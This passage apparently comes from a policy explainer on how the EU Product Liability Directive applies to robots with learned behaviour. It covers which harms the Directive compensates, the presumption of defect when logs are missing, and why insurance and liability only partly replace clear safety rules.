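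Many victims also never sue or can't prove their case. If only three of the ten people injured by the 1,000 robots win compensation, the manufacturer pays €150,000 and saves money by leaving out the €200,000 controller. The new rules on proof should raise the share of victims who win, though nobody can yet measure by how much. They will work best where other laws require logs and set clear limits, because courts presume the product defective if a log is missing or a limit is breached.

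The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves, although other laws may. Manufacturers also pay nothing for near misses, however many there are.

So liability is a poor replacement for a rule that is easy to write and check, such as a minimum passing distance. It is more useful for learned behaviour that nobody thought to regulate, provided the manufacturer can pay. Insurance could help manufacturers pay, and an insurer can also refuse to cover a start-up until it fits a safeguard, or charge it more for robots that learn without limits. But the Directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance, and a start-up with little to lose has little reason to buy it voluntarily.
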